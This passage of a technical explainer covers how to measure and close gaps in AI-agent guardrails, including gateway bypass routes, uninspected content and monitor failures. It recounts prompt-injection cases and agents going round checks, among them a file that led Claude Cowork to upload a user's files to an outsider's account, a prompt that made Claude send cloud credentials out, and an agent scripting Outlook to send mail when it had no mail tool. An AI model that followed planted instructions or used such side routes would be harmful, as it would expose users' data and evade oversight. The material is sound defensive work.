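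The revision deprecates sampling but keeps it working for at least twelve months. Servers that need a model should call a provider directly instead. This removes an awkward message from MCP, but the model request then comes from the server. If another company runs that server, the request never reaches the customer's model gateway.

A client can still open a long-lived stream to learn when a server's tools or resources change. Older session-based clients also remain in use, so a gateway has to support both protocol versions. Agentgateway 1.4.0 does this by choosing the path based on the version in each request. An operator has to test both paths, since a guardrail that works on one may not run on the other.

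### Name lookups and other traffic outside the web

Before a program connects to a named server, it usually asks a *resolver* for the server's numerical address. This lookup uses its own protocol, DNS, so a web gateway doesn't handle it. The requested name is a short piece of text that can leave the network even if the program never connects to anything. A company that inspects web bodies but lets an agent look up any name therefore leaves a small outgoing channel unread. The company's resolver can log names and refuse unapproved ones, but some programs bypass it by encrypting their lookups and sending them to an outside resolver inside ordinary-looking web requests.

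A name-lookup filter can stop a program from looking up an address but not from connecting to it, so the network also has to restrict connections. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that name-lookup filtering had not contained an agent in a training run.

Agents may also query databases, send mail or copy files over non-web protocols. Version 1.5 of agentgateway added features for such outgoing traffic, including routes for raw connections and better support for *CONNECT tunnels*. In a tunnel, the program names a destination, and the proxy opens the connection and relays whatever follows. The proxy can refuse the destination or require a login, but it doesn't interpret the bytes it relays. The proxy can also look up the destination's address, so the operator may be able to switch off outside lookups for the agent.

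### Decryption at a proxy

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. A model gateway can read the traffic sent to it because the program's encrypted connection ends there. A network proxy usually relays connections that end at another server. Without the decryption key, it can see only the destination's IP address, the timing and size of the traffic, and usually the destination's name.

To read more, the proxy has to stand in for the destination:

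1. The company creates its own certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of servers, and sets its machines to trust it.
2. When an agent connects to a provider, the proxy answers with a certificate in the provider's name, signed by the company's authority.
3. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real provider and checks the provider's certificate.
4. It decrypts each message from one connection, inspects it, and encrypts it again for the other.

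Some applications accept only a certificate or key that their developer has fixed in advance, a practice called *certificate pinning*. This protects users if someone tricks or compromises a certificate authority, but it also blocks the connection when an employer substitutes its own certificate to inspect traffic. The operator usually can't change the application, so they exempt its destination from decryption. If the exemption applies to a provider's address, it may cover every program that connects there. An exemption made for one desktop assistant can then leave an unenrolled script's calls to the same provider uninspected.

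Other programs fail because many programming libraries have their own list of trusted certificate authorities and ignore the machine's list. The right fix is to add the company's authority to the library's list. A developer in a hurry may instead turn off certificate checking, which leaves the program unable to detect an impostor anywhere on the route.

Decryption also concentrates risk in the proxy. It handles passwords, provider keys and confidential documents in readable form, and anyone who stole the authority's signing key could impersonate almost any site to the company's machines. The agent checks only the proxy's certificate, so it cannot tell whether the proxy has checked the provider's certificate carefully. On employees' laptops, the proxy may also read private messages, bank pages and medical information, so companies often exempt such sites and may be legally required to tell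 staff about the inspection. These privacy risks are much lower on a server that runs only agents, which makes it a sensible place to start decrypting traffic.

A proxy that decrypts TLS still needs a parser to read socket frames or gRPC messages, and it cannot read the encrypted pages in Anthropic's web search results.

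## How can an operator find out what is not being inspected?

Uninspected traffic raises no alerts, so an operator has to look for it. This takes four steps: drawing up a grid of routes and content types, comparing the gateway's log with records that other systems keep, sending a harmless marker through every route in every content type, and repeating the marker test after upgrades and during simulated outages.

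### Why a quiet log proves nothing

A guardrail raises an alert only when harmful content arrives, the guardrail reads it and the detector recognises it. A month without alerts may mean that nothing harmful arrived, or that a planted instruction arrived in a scanned document that no guardrail opened, and the log looks the same either way. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if two possible histories leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, no reliable rule can settle the claim from those records alone.

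The number of alerts can fall because less traffic is being inspected. If a team moves a busy application off the gateway, the gateway stops producing alerts for that application, and the dashboard appears to show an improvement.

A log that records only blocks has the same weakness for each message. If there is no entry, the guard may have found the message clean, or it may never have run. In the September 2026 edition of agentgateway's *View and customize logs*, the `guardrails` log field had one entry per intervention, such as a rejection or a masked number. According to agentgateway, since version 1.6 of the standalone edition, the field has an entry for every guard that ran, including `allow` when the guard let the content through. An operator can now list the model requests that have no entry for the expected guard, even if none of them contained anything harmful.

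The operator has to add this field to the log, because the default log line doesn't include it. The old sample filter in the September edition keeps only requests with at least one guardrail entry, which used to pick out the interventions. In version 1.6, the same filter keeps every checked request and discards the unchecked ones. An `allow` entry shows only that the guard ran, not how much of the message it read, so it helps to find path gaps but not content gaps.

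### Step 1: draw the grid

The grid has routes down the side and content types across the top. A list of routes that starts from the agent's tools will probably be too short, because an agent can often get the same result without using those tools. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, the blogger bengreenberg retells a story that Michael Forrester of Accenture told at a conference in Toronto. An employee wanted an agent to send email, but the company had given it no email tool, so the agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook with the employee's access.

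bengreenberg therefore recommends starting from an action, such as sending email, and listing every way the agent could perform it: the MCP tool, the shell, a browser where the employee is already signed in, and any access token within reach. The list should also record whose identity the mail service receives on each route. The tool may use a restricted account, while the shell and the browser carry all the employee's rights.

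*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring coverage, lists 15 paths that an agent's actions can take. An operator can use the list as a checklist. Some paths are easy to forget, such as background processes that outlive the call that started them, jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent.

Each cell then gets one of four labels:

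- **Read and enforced:** the inspector reads this content on this route and would stop a violation.
- **Read and logged:** the inspector reads the content, but a violation would go through.
- **Not read:** no inspector reads the content.
- **Unknown:** nobody has evidence either way.

Tallam similarly distinguishes mediation, where a system observes and evaluates an action, from enforcement, where it blocks or changes the action. By that definition, a guard that allows a message has mediated without enforcing. The label should therefore depend on what would happen to a violation, not on what happened to the last message.

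Each kind of check needs its own grid, because checks in the same product can read different things. Redpanda's undated documentation, *Agentic Data Plane*, describes another gateway in which prompt-attack detection runs only on input, a check that answers are grounded in their sources runs only on output, and a third kind of check only reports its findings.

The grid below covers a check for confidential data in an invented version of the invoice deployment. The model gateway blocks confidential text but skips tool arguments and files. The tool gateway is in log-only mode. The mail tool runs on the agent's own machine behind a hook, and the overnight script still calls the provider directly. A dash means the route doesn't carry that content.

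| Route | Prompts and replies | Tool arguments | Text of tool results | Images and PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to provider, through the model gateway | Read and enforced | Not read | Read and enforced | Not read |
| Agent to supplier server, through the tool gateway | – | Read and logged | Read and logged | Not read |
| Agent to local mail tool, with a hook | – | Read and enforced | Not read | Unknown |
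| Provider's hosted web search | – | Read and logged | Not read | Unknown |
| Overnight script to provider, directly | Not read | Not read | Not read | Not read |
| Failover address for the model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The search query counts only as "read and logged" because the gateway receives it after the provider has run the search. The unread search results are a minor gap in this grid, since public web pages rarely contain the company's secrets, but they would be one of the worst gaps in a grid for planted instructions.

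Documentation and settings are enough for a first draft. Version 1.2 of agentgateway introduced an experimental command-line tool for the gateway's Kubernetes edition that helps with this. One command shows the configuration the running gateway has loaded. Another traces the next request and lists the route it matched and the policies the gateway applied.

But a draft based on design can be wrong. Toyoda and colleagues reasoned that a control in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, could check calls to tool servers. When they ran one such product, ActPlane 0.1.8, it checked none of the seven tool calls in their test because none of its hooks covered them.

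### Step 2: compare independent records

A gateway's log can't list traffic that never reached the gateway, such as the direct calls that Datadog found. To find this traffic, the operator needs to compare the log with records from systems outside the gateway. Any entry in those records that is missing from the log is a lead to follow up.

| Outside record | Compare with | What a missing match suggests |
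|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage log and bill, by key | Model requests that the gateway forwarded | A program called the provider directly |
| Network flow logs | The gateway's own connections | Another machine connected to a provider |
| Log of a tool server or mail service | Calls in the tool gateway's log | A call arrived by another route |
| Usage log of the guardrail service | Requests that the gateway received | The gateway handled a request without the check |

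An operator can find requests that bypassed the gateway by matching each request the provider billed to one the gateway forwarded. Comparing totals can miss them. Suppose the gateway received 10,000 requests in March, blocked 300 and forwarded 9,700, while the provider billed the company for 10,000. The number received equals the number billed, but 300 of the billed requests reached the provider by another route.

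Token counts are a poor substitute for matching, because systems count differently. In version 1.6, agentgateway removed a setting that left cached tokens out of its counts, so an operator who relied on it could see counts that differ from earlier months even if traffic had not changed. Normally, agentgateway logs every request it processes, but an operator who filters the log to keep only errors discards most of the entries needed for the comparison.

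Zhao recommends checking the agent's log and the outside record against each other. An action that appears only in the outside record suggests a missing log entry or an uninspected route, while one that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

An entry that appears in one log but not another can have several causes. In a teaching example by Zhao, a mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The cause can't be determined from these records, so Zhao labels the case undecidable and names the record that would resolve it, such as the identity of the sending program. Giving each agent its own account and key would prevent much of this ambiguity.

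The comparison works only if something other than the agent keeps the second record. Many products offer tamper-evident logs, in which each entry includes a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, of the one before. The hashes reveal later edits, but not events that were never logged. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent program kept about itself. The hashes revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the program revealed all 28.

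Toyoda and colleagues used kernel records as their outside source. In one set-up, they combined the agent program's own permission checks with a gateway and ran 15 scripted actions. The two controls checked all seven tool calls. The kernel records showed that the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials, took effect without any check. A deployment's own logs can therefore look complete while missing about half of what the agent does. Because the researchers chose the mix of actions, the result does not estimate how much real traffic goes unchecked.

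### Step 3: send a marker through every cell

A *marker* is a harmless piece of content that the policy should block. For the confidentiality check, it could be a memo about an invented project that carries the company's "Confidential" label, like the "Project Bunny" message in the Copilot case. The operator puts a different code in each marker to trace log entries back to the cell being tested, and uses test accounts so that a failed test does no damage. For each format, the operator also sends a copy without the marker, because a gateway that rejects every PDF would block the marked one even if the guardrail couldn't read it.

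The marker must be something the guard being tested is designed to detect. If the operator invents a random string and adds a text pattern to catch it, the test covers the pattern guard but not a language-model detector running alongside it, which may read different parts of the message. Similarly, an invented card number must pass the Luhn checksum, or the built-in pattern in agentgateway 1.6 will not match it.

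The result depends on what happened to the marker and what the log shows.

| Marker | Guard's log entry | Label for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Block | Read and enforced |
| Delivered | Violation | Read and logged |
| Delivered | `allow` | Not read, if the guard stops the same marker in plain text |
| Delivered | None | Not read, if the log records every guard that ran |
| Stopped | None | Unknown, because something else may have stopped it |

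Both observations are necessary, and Toyoda and colleagues build them into their framework. Before each measurement, they send an action that the policy must deny, and they proceed only if the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the log. This prevents false results from a control that has started but is not yet enforcing anything. They also check that a denied action left no trace in the kernel records. For a marked email, the operator can make the same check in the recipient's test mailbox.

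Toyoda and colleagues replay fixed actions instead of asking a model to choose them, which makes runs comparable. It also keeps operators from mistaking a model's refusal for a successful block. If a test relies on a model to call the mail tool and the model declines, the email doesn't go out, but no inspector stopped it.

Some gaps appear only in a longer exchange. AI in Testing Daily recommends a single flow that includes a prompt the guardrail should block, a safe prompt whose reply it should block, and a tool call the agent has no permission to make. An inspector may read only the first part of a file or long message, so the operator can put one marker near the start and another near the end. To test a hosted tool that fetches web pages, the operator can publish a page containing the marker on its own site.

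One blocked marker may not show that all traffic is inspected. MuleSoft, which makes integration software, documents a guardrail for messages between agents that can check only a sample of them. According to the undated page, the guardrail selects messages by conversation identifier by default, so repeated markers in one conversation would count as a single test. If it checks 90% of conversations, a marker in one conversation will usually be blocked, wrongly suggesting that coverage is complete. The operator would need markers in 29 separate conversations for a 95% chance of at least one miss, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05.

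### Step 4: repeat after upgrades, and switch off the checking service

An upgrade can change which policy applies to a request, so an operator should rerun the markers after each one and compare the new grid with the old. Release notes help the operator decide where to look first. For example, agentgateway 1.6 began to require an exact match for the standard model paths in the standalone edition's simplified configuration. If a program adds a team name in front of such a path, the gateway now forwards the request without converting its format, unless the operator has configured the prefix. The notes do not cover whether prompt guards still run on that request, but a marker would show it.

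The test also needs to cover failure of the guardrail service. AI in Testing Daily suggests triggering a timeout or a server error from the service during a live chat, then confirming that the application stops safely and logs the failure.

Several other products document that they fail closed by default, as agentgateway does. MuleSoft rejects the request with status code 503, and Redpanda rejects it if its gateway can't complete the evaluation. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, in version 0.28.0, also rejects the request if its guardrail service, Model Armor, can't process it. The test should find that traffic stops in a new installation of one of these products, but in an older one someone may have changed the setting during an outage. If an operator sets MuleSoft's policy to fail open, it logs each failure and puts the reason `service_unavailable` in the response headers, so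 the operator can count the unchecked requests.

The operator should also switch off the gateway and check that other workers cannot carry out the protected action. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a design for confirming that an agent's action still matches an earlier approval, recommends this test before a company claims that its gate enforces anything. Wang also recommends calling the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, because an administrator's account might be refused or admitted for different reasons. Any emergency route should require separate authorisation and leave a record, and a fallback inside ordinary retry code does neither. These are design recommendations, and Wang reports no deployment that has passed the tests.

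### What better coverage is worth

An operator with a limited budget has to choose between a better detector and better coverage. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that 80% of harmful items take a route where the guardrail runs, the guardrail reads the harmful part of 60% of those, and the detector recognises 95% of what it reads. The deployment then catches 45.6% of the harmful items (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.95).

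| Improvement | On the path | Content read | Detection | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 95% | 45.6% |
| Better detector | 80% | 60% | 99% | 47.5% |
| All traffic on the path | 100% | 60% | 95% | 57.0% |
| All content read | 80% | 100% | 95% | 76.0% |
| All traffic on the path and all content read | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95.0% |

The better detector eliminates four-fifths of the detection errors but adds only 1.9 percentage points, because most of the harmful items never reach it.

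The calculation assumes that the three rates are independent, so that an item's route doesn't affect whether the guardrail can read it or the detector can recognise it. If an operator measures each rate only on the items that passed the previous stage, the first row doesn't need this assumption, but the forecasts in the other rows still do. If the missing 20% of traffic comes from the overnight script and consists mostly of scans, the guardrail might read only 10% of it. Moving the script to the gateway would then add 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.95, or 1.9 percentage points, which is no more than the better detector would add.

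The rates also have to apply to harmful items, which may not be distributed like ordinary traffic. Ordinary traffic may be a fair guide to accidents, such as an employee pasting a confidential paragraph into a prompt. But an outsider who plants instructions can choose where to put them. If the guardrail never reads scans, an outsider who always uses scans gets every instruction past it, whatever the average rate is. Even an outsider who doesn't know the deployment can try repeatedly. If each of five independent attempts has a 45.6% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.456⁵, or about 98%.

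So for planted instructions, the worst cell matters more than the average. The most urgent cells are those where outsiders can supply the content and the agent can act on it. In the invoice deployment, these are probably the cells for PDFs and scans from suppliers, even if such files make up a small share of the traffic.

### What an operator can claim as covered

A coverage figure depends on a list of routes, and the list may be wrong. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes an experimental operating system whose kernel checks an agent's tool calls. The first version of the paper claimed that the system mediated all 123 paths from the agent to the system. The July 2026 revision withdraws this claim. Son rebuilt the test program, which counted 59 paths and found 43 of them mediated. The other 16 fall into three groups:

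- Five only read descriptive information, such as the list of available tools.
- Five touch no resource that the policy governs.
- Six do reach resources and have no check yet. They store and fetch data, read and write stored values, and send and receive messages. Son has postponed their checks to a later version.

Of the 59 paths, 43 (73%) are mediated. Excluding the ten that Son considers harmless raises the share to 43 of 49 (88%). The second figure is more relevant to risk, but it relies on Son's judgement that those ten are harmless. Wang cautions that calling an operation a "read" does not exempt it from checks, because a read can disclose data. Son's five reads appear to return only catalogue information, so exempting them seems reasonable.

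Son obtained the new count in a single run, and it covers only synchronous calls. The paper's description of the design also seems to imply one more checked path than the test found, a discrepancy that readers can discover only because Son published the breakdown. The revised claim is more useful to an operator than the original because it identifies the six paths that still need work.

Wang adds that, in its coverage figure, a company must label routes it only observes as such and leave uncovered routes out of any claim about enforcement. A log-only trial can reveal missing connections and mistaken verdicts, but it can't show that the system prevented anything. Wang also asks the company to report coverage as a share of all attempts within scope, including unsupported ones, and warns that finding no bypass in a test doesn't prove that none exists.

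The grid for the invoice deployment has 21 cells that carry content. Three are "read and enforced", three are "read and logged", nine are "not read" and six are "unknown". Under Wang's rule, the company can claim enforcement only in the three "read and enforced" cells. Zhao would also have the company state the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that support the claim and who keeps them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. "All our agent traffic goes through a guardrail" meets none of these conditions. The company could instead claim that, in March, the hook checked the arguments of every call to the mail tool against version 3 of the confidentiality policy, and that every message from the agent's account in the mail service's delivery log has a matching check.

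## Which designs close the gaps, and what do they cost?

To close a path gap, the operator has to disable the route around the inspector by removing something that route needs, usually its credentials or network connection.

### Credentials and outgoing connections

A direct call to a model provider needs a valid key. If only the gateway holds the company's provider keys and the operator revokes all the old ones, the overnight invoice script, which calls the provider directly, stops working that day. When its owner complains, the operator learns of a route that the gateway's log never showed. Similarly, if only the tool gateway has the password for the supplier records, a server that a developer starts on a laptop can't open them.

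An employee's personal key would still work, so the operator also needs to restrict *egress*, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*, last updated in November 2025, describes applications that reach Bedrock through a private endpoint and need no internet connection. A policy on the endpoint limits who may call which model, but it applies only to calls that use the endpoint. An organisation-wide permission rule depends on the caller's identity rather than the call's route, but it doesn't apply to callers from outside the organisation's accounts. An operator needs both because each covers calls that the other misses.

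Data can still leak through an approved destination. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, describes a leak in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that at the time ran in a virtual machine. A proxy allowed connections only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's interface. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files to an outsider's Anthropic account. The proxy checked the destination but not whose account the request would use.

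This was a content gap because the request went through the proxy, but the proxy didn't read the part that mattered. Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests carrying the token issued to that machine. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside material. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function it offers. By that reasoning, approving a mail service's domain lets an agent write to anyone.

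The customer's egress rules have no effect on hosted tools, because the provider fetches the pages from its own network. An operator can configure the model gateway to block requests that list a hosted tool, and can offer a search tool behind the tool gateway instead. The company then has to run or buy a search service.

### Guardrails required by the account

A cloud provider can also require calls to carry a guardrail. Turbot (2026), a vendor of cloud-policy software, points out that Bedrock's guardrails protect only the calls they are attached to. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) announced a condition for permission rules, `bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier`, that names the guardrail a call must carry. Bedrock rejects a call that specifies a different one. Naming the guardrail matters because a rule that accepted any guardrail would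 also accept one with every filter turned off.

With this condition, developers still have to add the guardrail to each call. Since April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, an administrator can have Bedrock apply one automatically to every model call in an account or a whole organisation. Three settings determine how much it covers:

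- **Region.** An administrator has to create the guardrail in each region. For a single account, enforcement also has to be turned on region by region, so a team that starts using a new region has no enforced guardrail there until someone adds it.
- **Models.** The administrator can include or exclude particular models.
- **Tags.** The "Selective" setting follows the calling program's input tags, while the "Comprehensive" setting ignores them and covers the whole prompt.

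AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (preview edition, January 2026) advises administrators to set `input_tags` to `ignore` so that application teams can't narrow the check. The sample policy beside this advice sets it to `honor`, so an administrator who copies the sample still lets application teams narrow the check.

If the organisation, the account and the request each specify a guardrail, all three run and the strictest rule applies. This guarantees a security team a minimum level of protection, which agentgateway's policy merging doesn't.

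A mistake in such a policy can affect the whole company. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* (May 2026 copy) warns that a malformed guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call in the target organisation fail, and recommends starting with a few accounts. The April announcement also lists "non-enforcement of safeguards" as a possible result of a wrong identifier. An application may therefore keep working without protection, so the operator should send a marker through each account after every change.

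The policy covers only Bedrock. A program that calls another provider is outside it, which is one more reason to restrict egress as well.

### Sandboxes for local tools

A gateway can't read a local tool server's stdio traffic, but the operator can run the server in a *sandbox*, where the operating system limits what a program can reach. Anthropic sandboxed Claude Code's commands, which by default can write only inside the project folder and can't use the network. The sandbox also reduced permission requests to the user by 84%, since commands that can do little damage don't need approval.

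Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, they broke when the machine was updated, and some needed to reach programs on the laptop itself, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow. An operator who plans to sandbox every local tool will probably run into the same exceptions, and each one needs its own check.

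Reviewing local tools before installation can partly replace inspecting them while they run. Anthropic notes that a company can read a local tool's code and lock it to one version, whereas the owner of a remote server can change its behaviour after the company has approved it. Remote tools are therefore harder to review in advance, though they are easier to inspect while they run.

Isolation can also create a blind spot. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so it recorded one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges this isn't live monitoring.

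The sandbox also has to be active before any outside code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the folder's settings during start-up, and those settings could define a hook, which is a command that runs automatically. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees.

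### Reading every part and refusing the rest

Closing a content gap takes a parser that separates a message into known parts, a check for each part, and a rule for the rest. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that applies all three to the arguments of tool calls. Code inside the agent's client library intercepts each call and sends it to a separate server. The server collects every string in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 strings. If it reaches either limit, it marks the call as suspicious instead of passing the part it read.

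In Aegis's tests, the server found harmful content at levels 9 and 20. It flagged a call with content at level 50 because it couldn't read that far. AWS's sample hook, by contrast, reads only top-level strings.

The server then compares the strings with 22 text patterns and applies the operator's policies, and the result is to allow the call, block it or hold it for a person. Yuan and colleagues report three results:

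- Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that they assembled from published techniques.
- It wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used "or" in a legitimate way.
- It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls on a local installation, and more than 23.1 milliseconds for one call in a hundred.

The delay is the most reliable of these figures. The perfect score is weak evidence of how Aegis would handle new attacks, because the system's own designers assembled the 48 test attacks. Even if those had been a random sample of real attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). Aegis applies its patterns to the arguments of tool calls, so it doesn't address instructions that arrive in a tool result until they lead to a suspicious call.

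A rule for leftovers also has to cover conditions that the inspector can't evaluate. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. It distinguishes a false condition from one it couldn't evaluate, and allows a call only if every relevant condition evaluates without an error. A missing field therefore can't cause a call to be allowed, whereas it can with a Deny rule in agentgateway.

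LeanGuard also blocks tools whose effects nobody has described, such as a general shell command. Calls to such tools made up 13% of those it blocked in one set of attack tests. This rule follows a strict reading of Saltzer and Schroeder's default, and it would make a coding assistant nearly useless.

Quarantine is the milder alternative. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) have the agent attach a structured statement of what each call will do, which a gateway compares with its own records. The gateway refuses the call if the statement contradicts the records. If the statement is incomplete or uncertain, the gateway quarantines the call for a person to review, and nothing runs in the meantime. It never approves malformed input. If one field is unreadable and another contradicts the records, the gateway still refuses, so a damaged field can't hide a contradiction.

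For the invoice job, an unread scan could go to review, while a payment to an account that isn't on file would fail at once. Zhu and Wang tested the design on 136 scenarios they wrote themselves, and every outcome matched the specification. This shows that the program follows its rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules stop real attacks. They have not tested the step after a reviewer approves a call, when the gateway has to look up the current facts again because the supplier's record may have changed while the call was waiting.

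### Where should the check run?

People who build these systems disagree about whether an operator should focus first on a central gateway, a check beside each tool, or hard limits on what the agent can reach.

**The central gateway.** *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced guardrails on AWS's gateway for agents in June. Its main argument is that the check runs outside the agent's code, so it applies however independently the agent behaves. A faulty or compromised agent cannot switch the check off. A new agent that uses the gateway gets the company's rules without any work by its developer, and all decisions go into one log.

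The usual objections to a gateway are that it can't inspect what it doesn't receive, such as a local tool's arguments, and that it often lacks the conversation needed to judge a call. The operator can weaken the first objection by blocking routes that bypass the gateway, but the second remains.

**A check beside the tool** runs just before the tool does, when the arguments are complete and the program can look up facts that a gateway might lack. LeanGuard's policies can check whether an order belongs to the customer in the conversation, or whether the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. LeanGuard doesn't count text in a tool result as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer agreed has no effect.

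Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call only if the written policy permits it. The proof guarantees safety in practice only if the system reports the database's state faithfully and every consequential tool call passes through the monitor. The second condition is complete mediation, so the proof covers detection errors against the written policy but assumes there are no path gaps.

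Tests of LeanGuard used five Qwen models. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents without LeanGuard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in about 2% of conversations. Agents with LeanGuard made none. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% when it explained each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. When it gave no reason, success fell to 68.9%, a significant drop. Agents that received no explanation also repeated refused calls more often, which supports returning specific error messages.

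A second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection. For this benchmark, LeanGuard allowed the agents to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything.

| DTap, average of five models | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection succeeds | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect prompt injection succeeds | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Agent completes a harmless task | 53.1% | 12.5% |

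Most of this protection came from forbidding changes to data, so the last row matters as much as the first two. In the telecom tasks, which rarely need such changes, harmless work continued at about 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A company could expect similar results if its agents mostly look things up, but not if they issue refunds.

The main objection to a check beside the tool is that someone has to install it in every agent. Aegis supports 14 frameworks, but Yuan and colleagues exclude calls made outside the client library they modify. Aegis intercepts calls in each agent but judges them on a separate server, so a company can manage its policy in one place. It still doesn't check calls from agents where nobody has installed it.

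The third group argues for putting hard limits first, because both kinds of inspection are probabilistic and will always let some harm through. Anthropic supports this with its own figures. A classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code misses about 17% of overeager actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless commands. On one benchmark, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when an attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

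Human approval is no more reliable. Users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as requests accumulated. The high approval rate weakens the case for relying on users to approve unread scans or shell commands, unless such requests are rare. It doesn't prove carelessness, though, since most requests are probably harmless.

The most persuasive evidence comes from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code, and in 24 of 25 trials the prompt led Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Blocking the connection would have stopped the transfer in every trial, as would a sandbox that kept the credentials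 out of Claude's reach.

However, Anthropic's own experience shows why limits aren't enough. The Cowork leak went through a permitted destination, and the fix was a proxy that reads requests. Anthropic also inspects tool results in Claude Code and Cowork, using proxies that can pass them to a small, fast classifier before the model reads them. It does this because once a planted instruction has worked, the log records only a successful, authorised call. The post gives no accuracy figures for this classifier.

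### What limits can and cannot stop

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system can achieve by limiting what agents do, without reading content. When a user starts a task, DelegateGuard creates a grant that lists the kinds of data the agent may handle, what it may do with them, where it may send them and for what purpose. An agent that delegates work can pass on part of its grant but can't add to it. If the user cancels the task, its grant and all grants derived from that grant end. A monitor outside the model checks each action against the grant in one or two millionths of a second.

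In the main test, agents running one small model carried out 45 workflows containing planted instructions and 45 harmless ones. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 to 9, and the agents completed all the harmless tasks with it in place. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read.

A second test used scripted agents to compare several defences on the same workflows.

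| Defence | Attacked workflows that leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which data may go where | 20% | 100% |
| Monitor that blocks any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

On this measure, a fixed list of approved destinations did as well as DelegateGuard, a more elaborate system. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten actions, while the list permitted them. An operator with little time could start with the list and get most of the benefit.

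Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that the remaining leaks are unavoidable for any monitor that ignores content. Suppose such a monitor permits a harmless comment on a public page. A second comment, from the same agent with the same declared purpose and data labels, differs only in that its text contains a secret. The monitor doesn't read the text, so it must permit the second comment too.

The content monitor in the table stopped these leaks, but it also stopped four-fifths of the harmless work because it blocked the secret even when the user was entitled to receive it. A monitor that read only messages to outsiders would probably have stopped much less of that work.

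DelegateGuard depends on careful configuration. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the grants, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard also needs a separate egress policy, since the monitor cannot control a tool that opens its own connection.

These results favour putting limits first. A limit on destinations holds however an instruction is worded, and it reduces the number of messages that need inspection. Inspection is still necessary for actions within the agent's rights, such as sending the email that gives the accounts department a false account number. An operator can check that email's recipient and content beside the mail tool, and check the supplier's PDF at a gateway, which is better placed to read it before the model does.

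Official advice is similar, at least as Zhu and Wang summarise it. OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends giving agents only the privileges they need and requiring approval for high-impact actions. The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute, emphasises documentation, testing, human oversight and monitoring. For matters beyond containment, Anthropic refers readers to NIST's project on the identity and authorisation of AI agents, and to guidance on adopting agentic AI from six national agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre.

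### Delay, false alarms and outages

The delay depends mostly on the kind of check. Aegis's median delay would add about 0.2 seconds to a job with 20 tool calls, while the half-second that Cloudflare estimates for each guardrail evaluation would add 10 seconds. Calls held for human review take far longer. Aegis pauses the whole agent for up to five minutes while it waits for a reviewer, which doesn't work for an overnight script with no reviewer on duty. Checking a full reply before release also prevents the user from reading it as it is generated.

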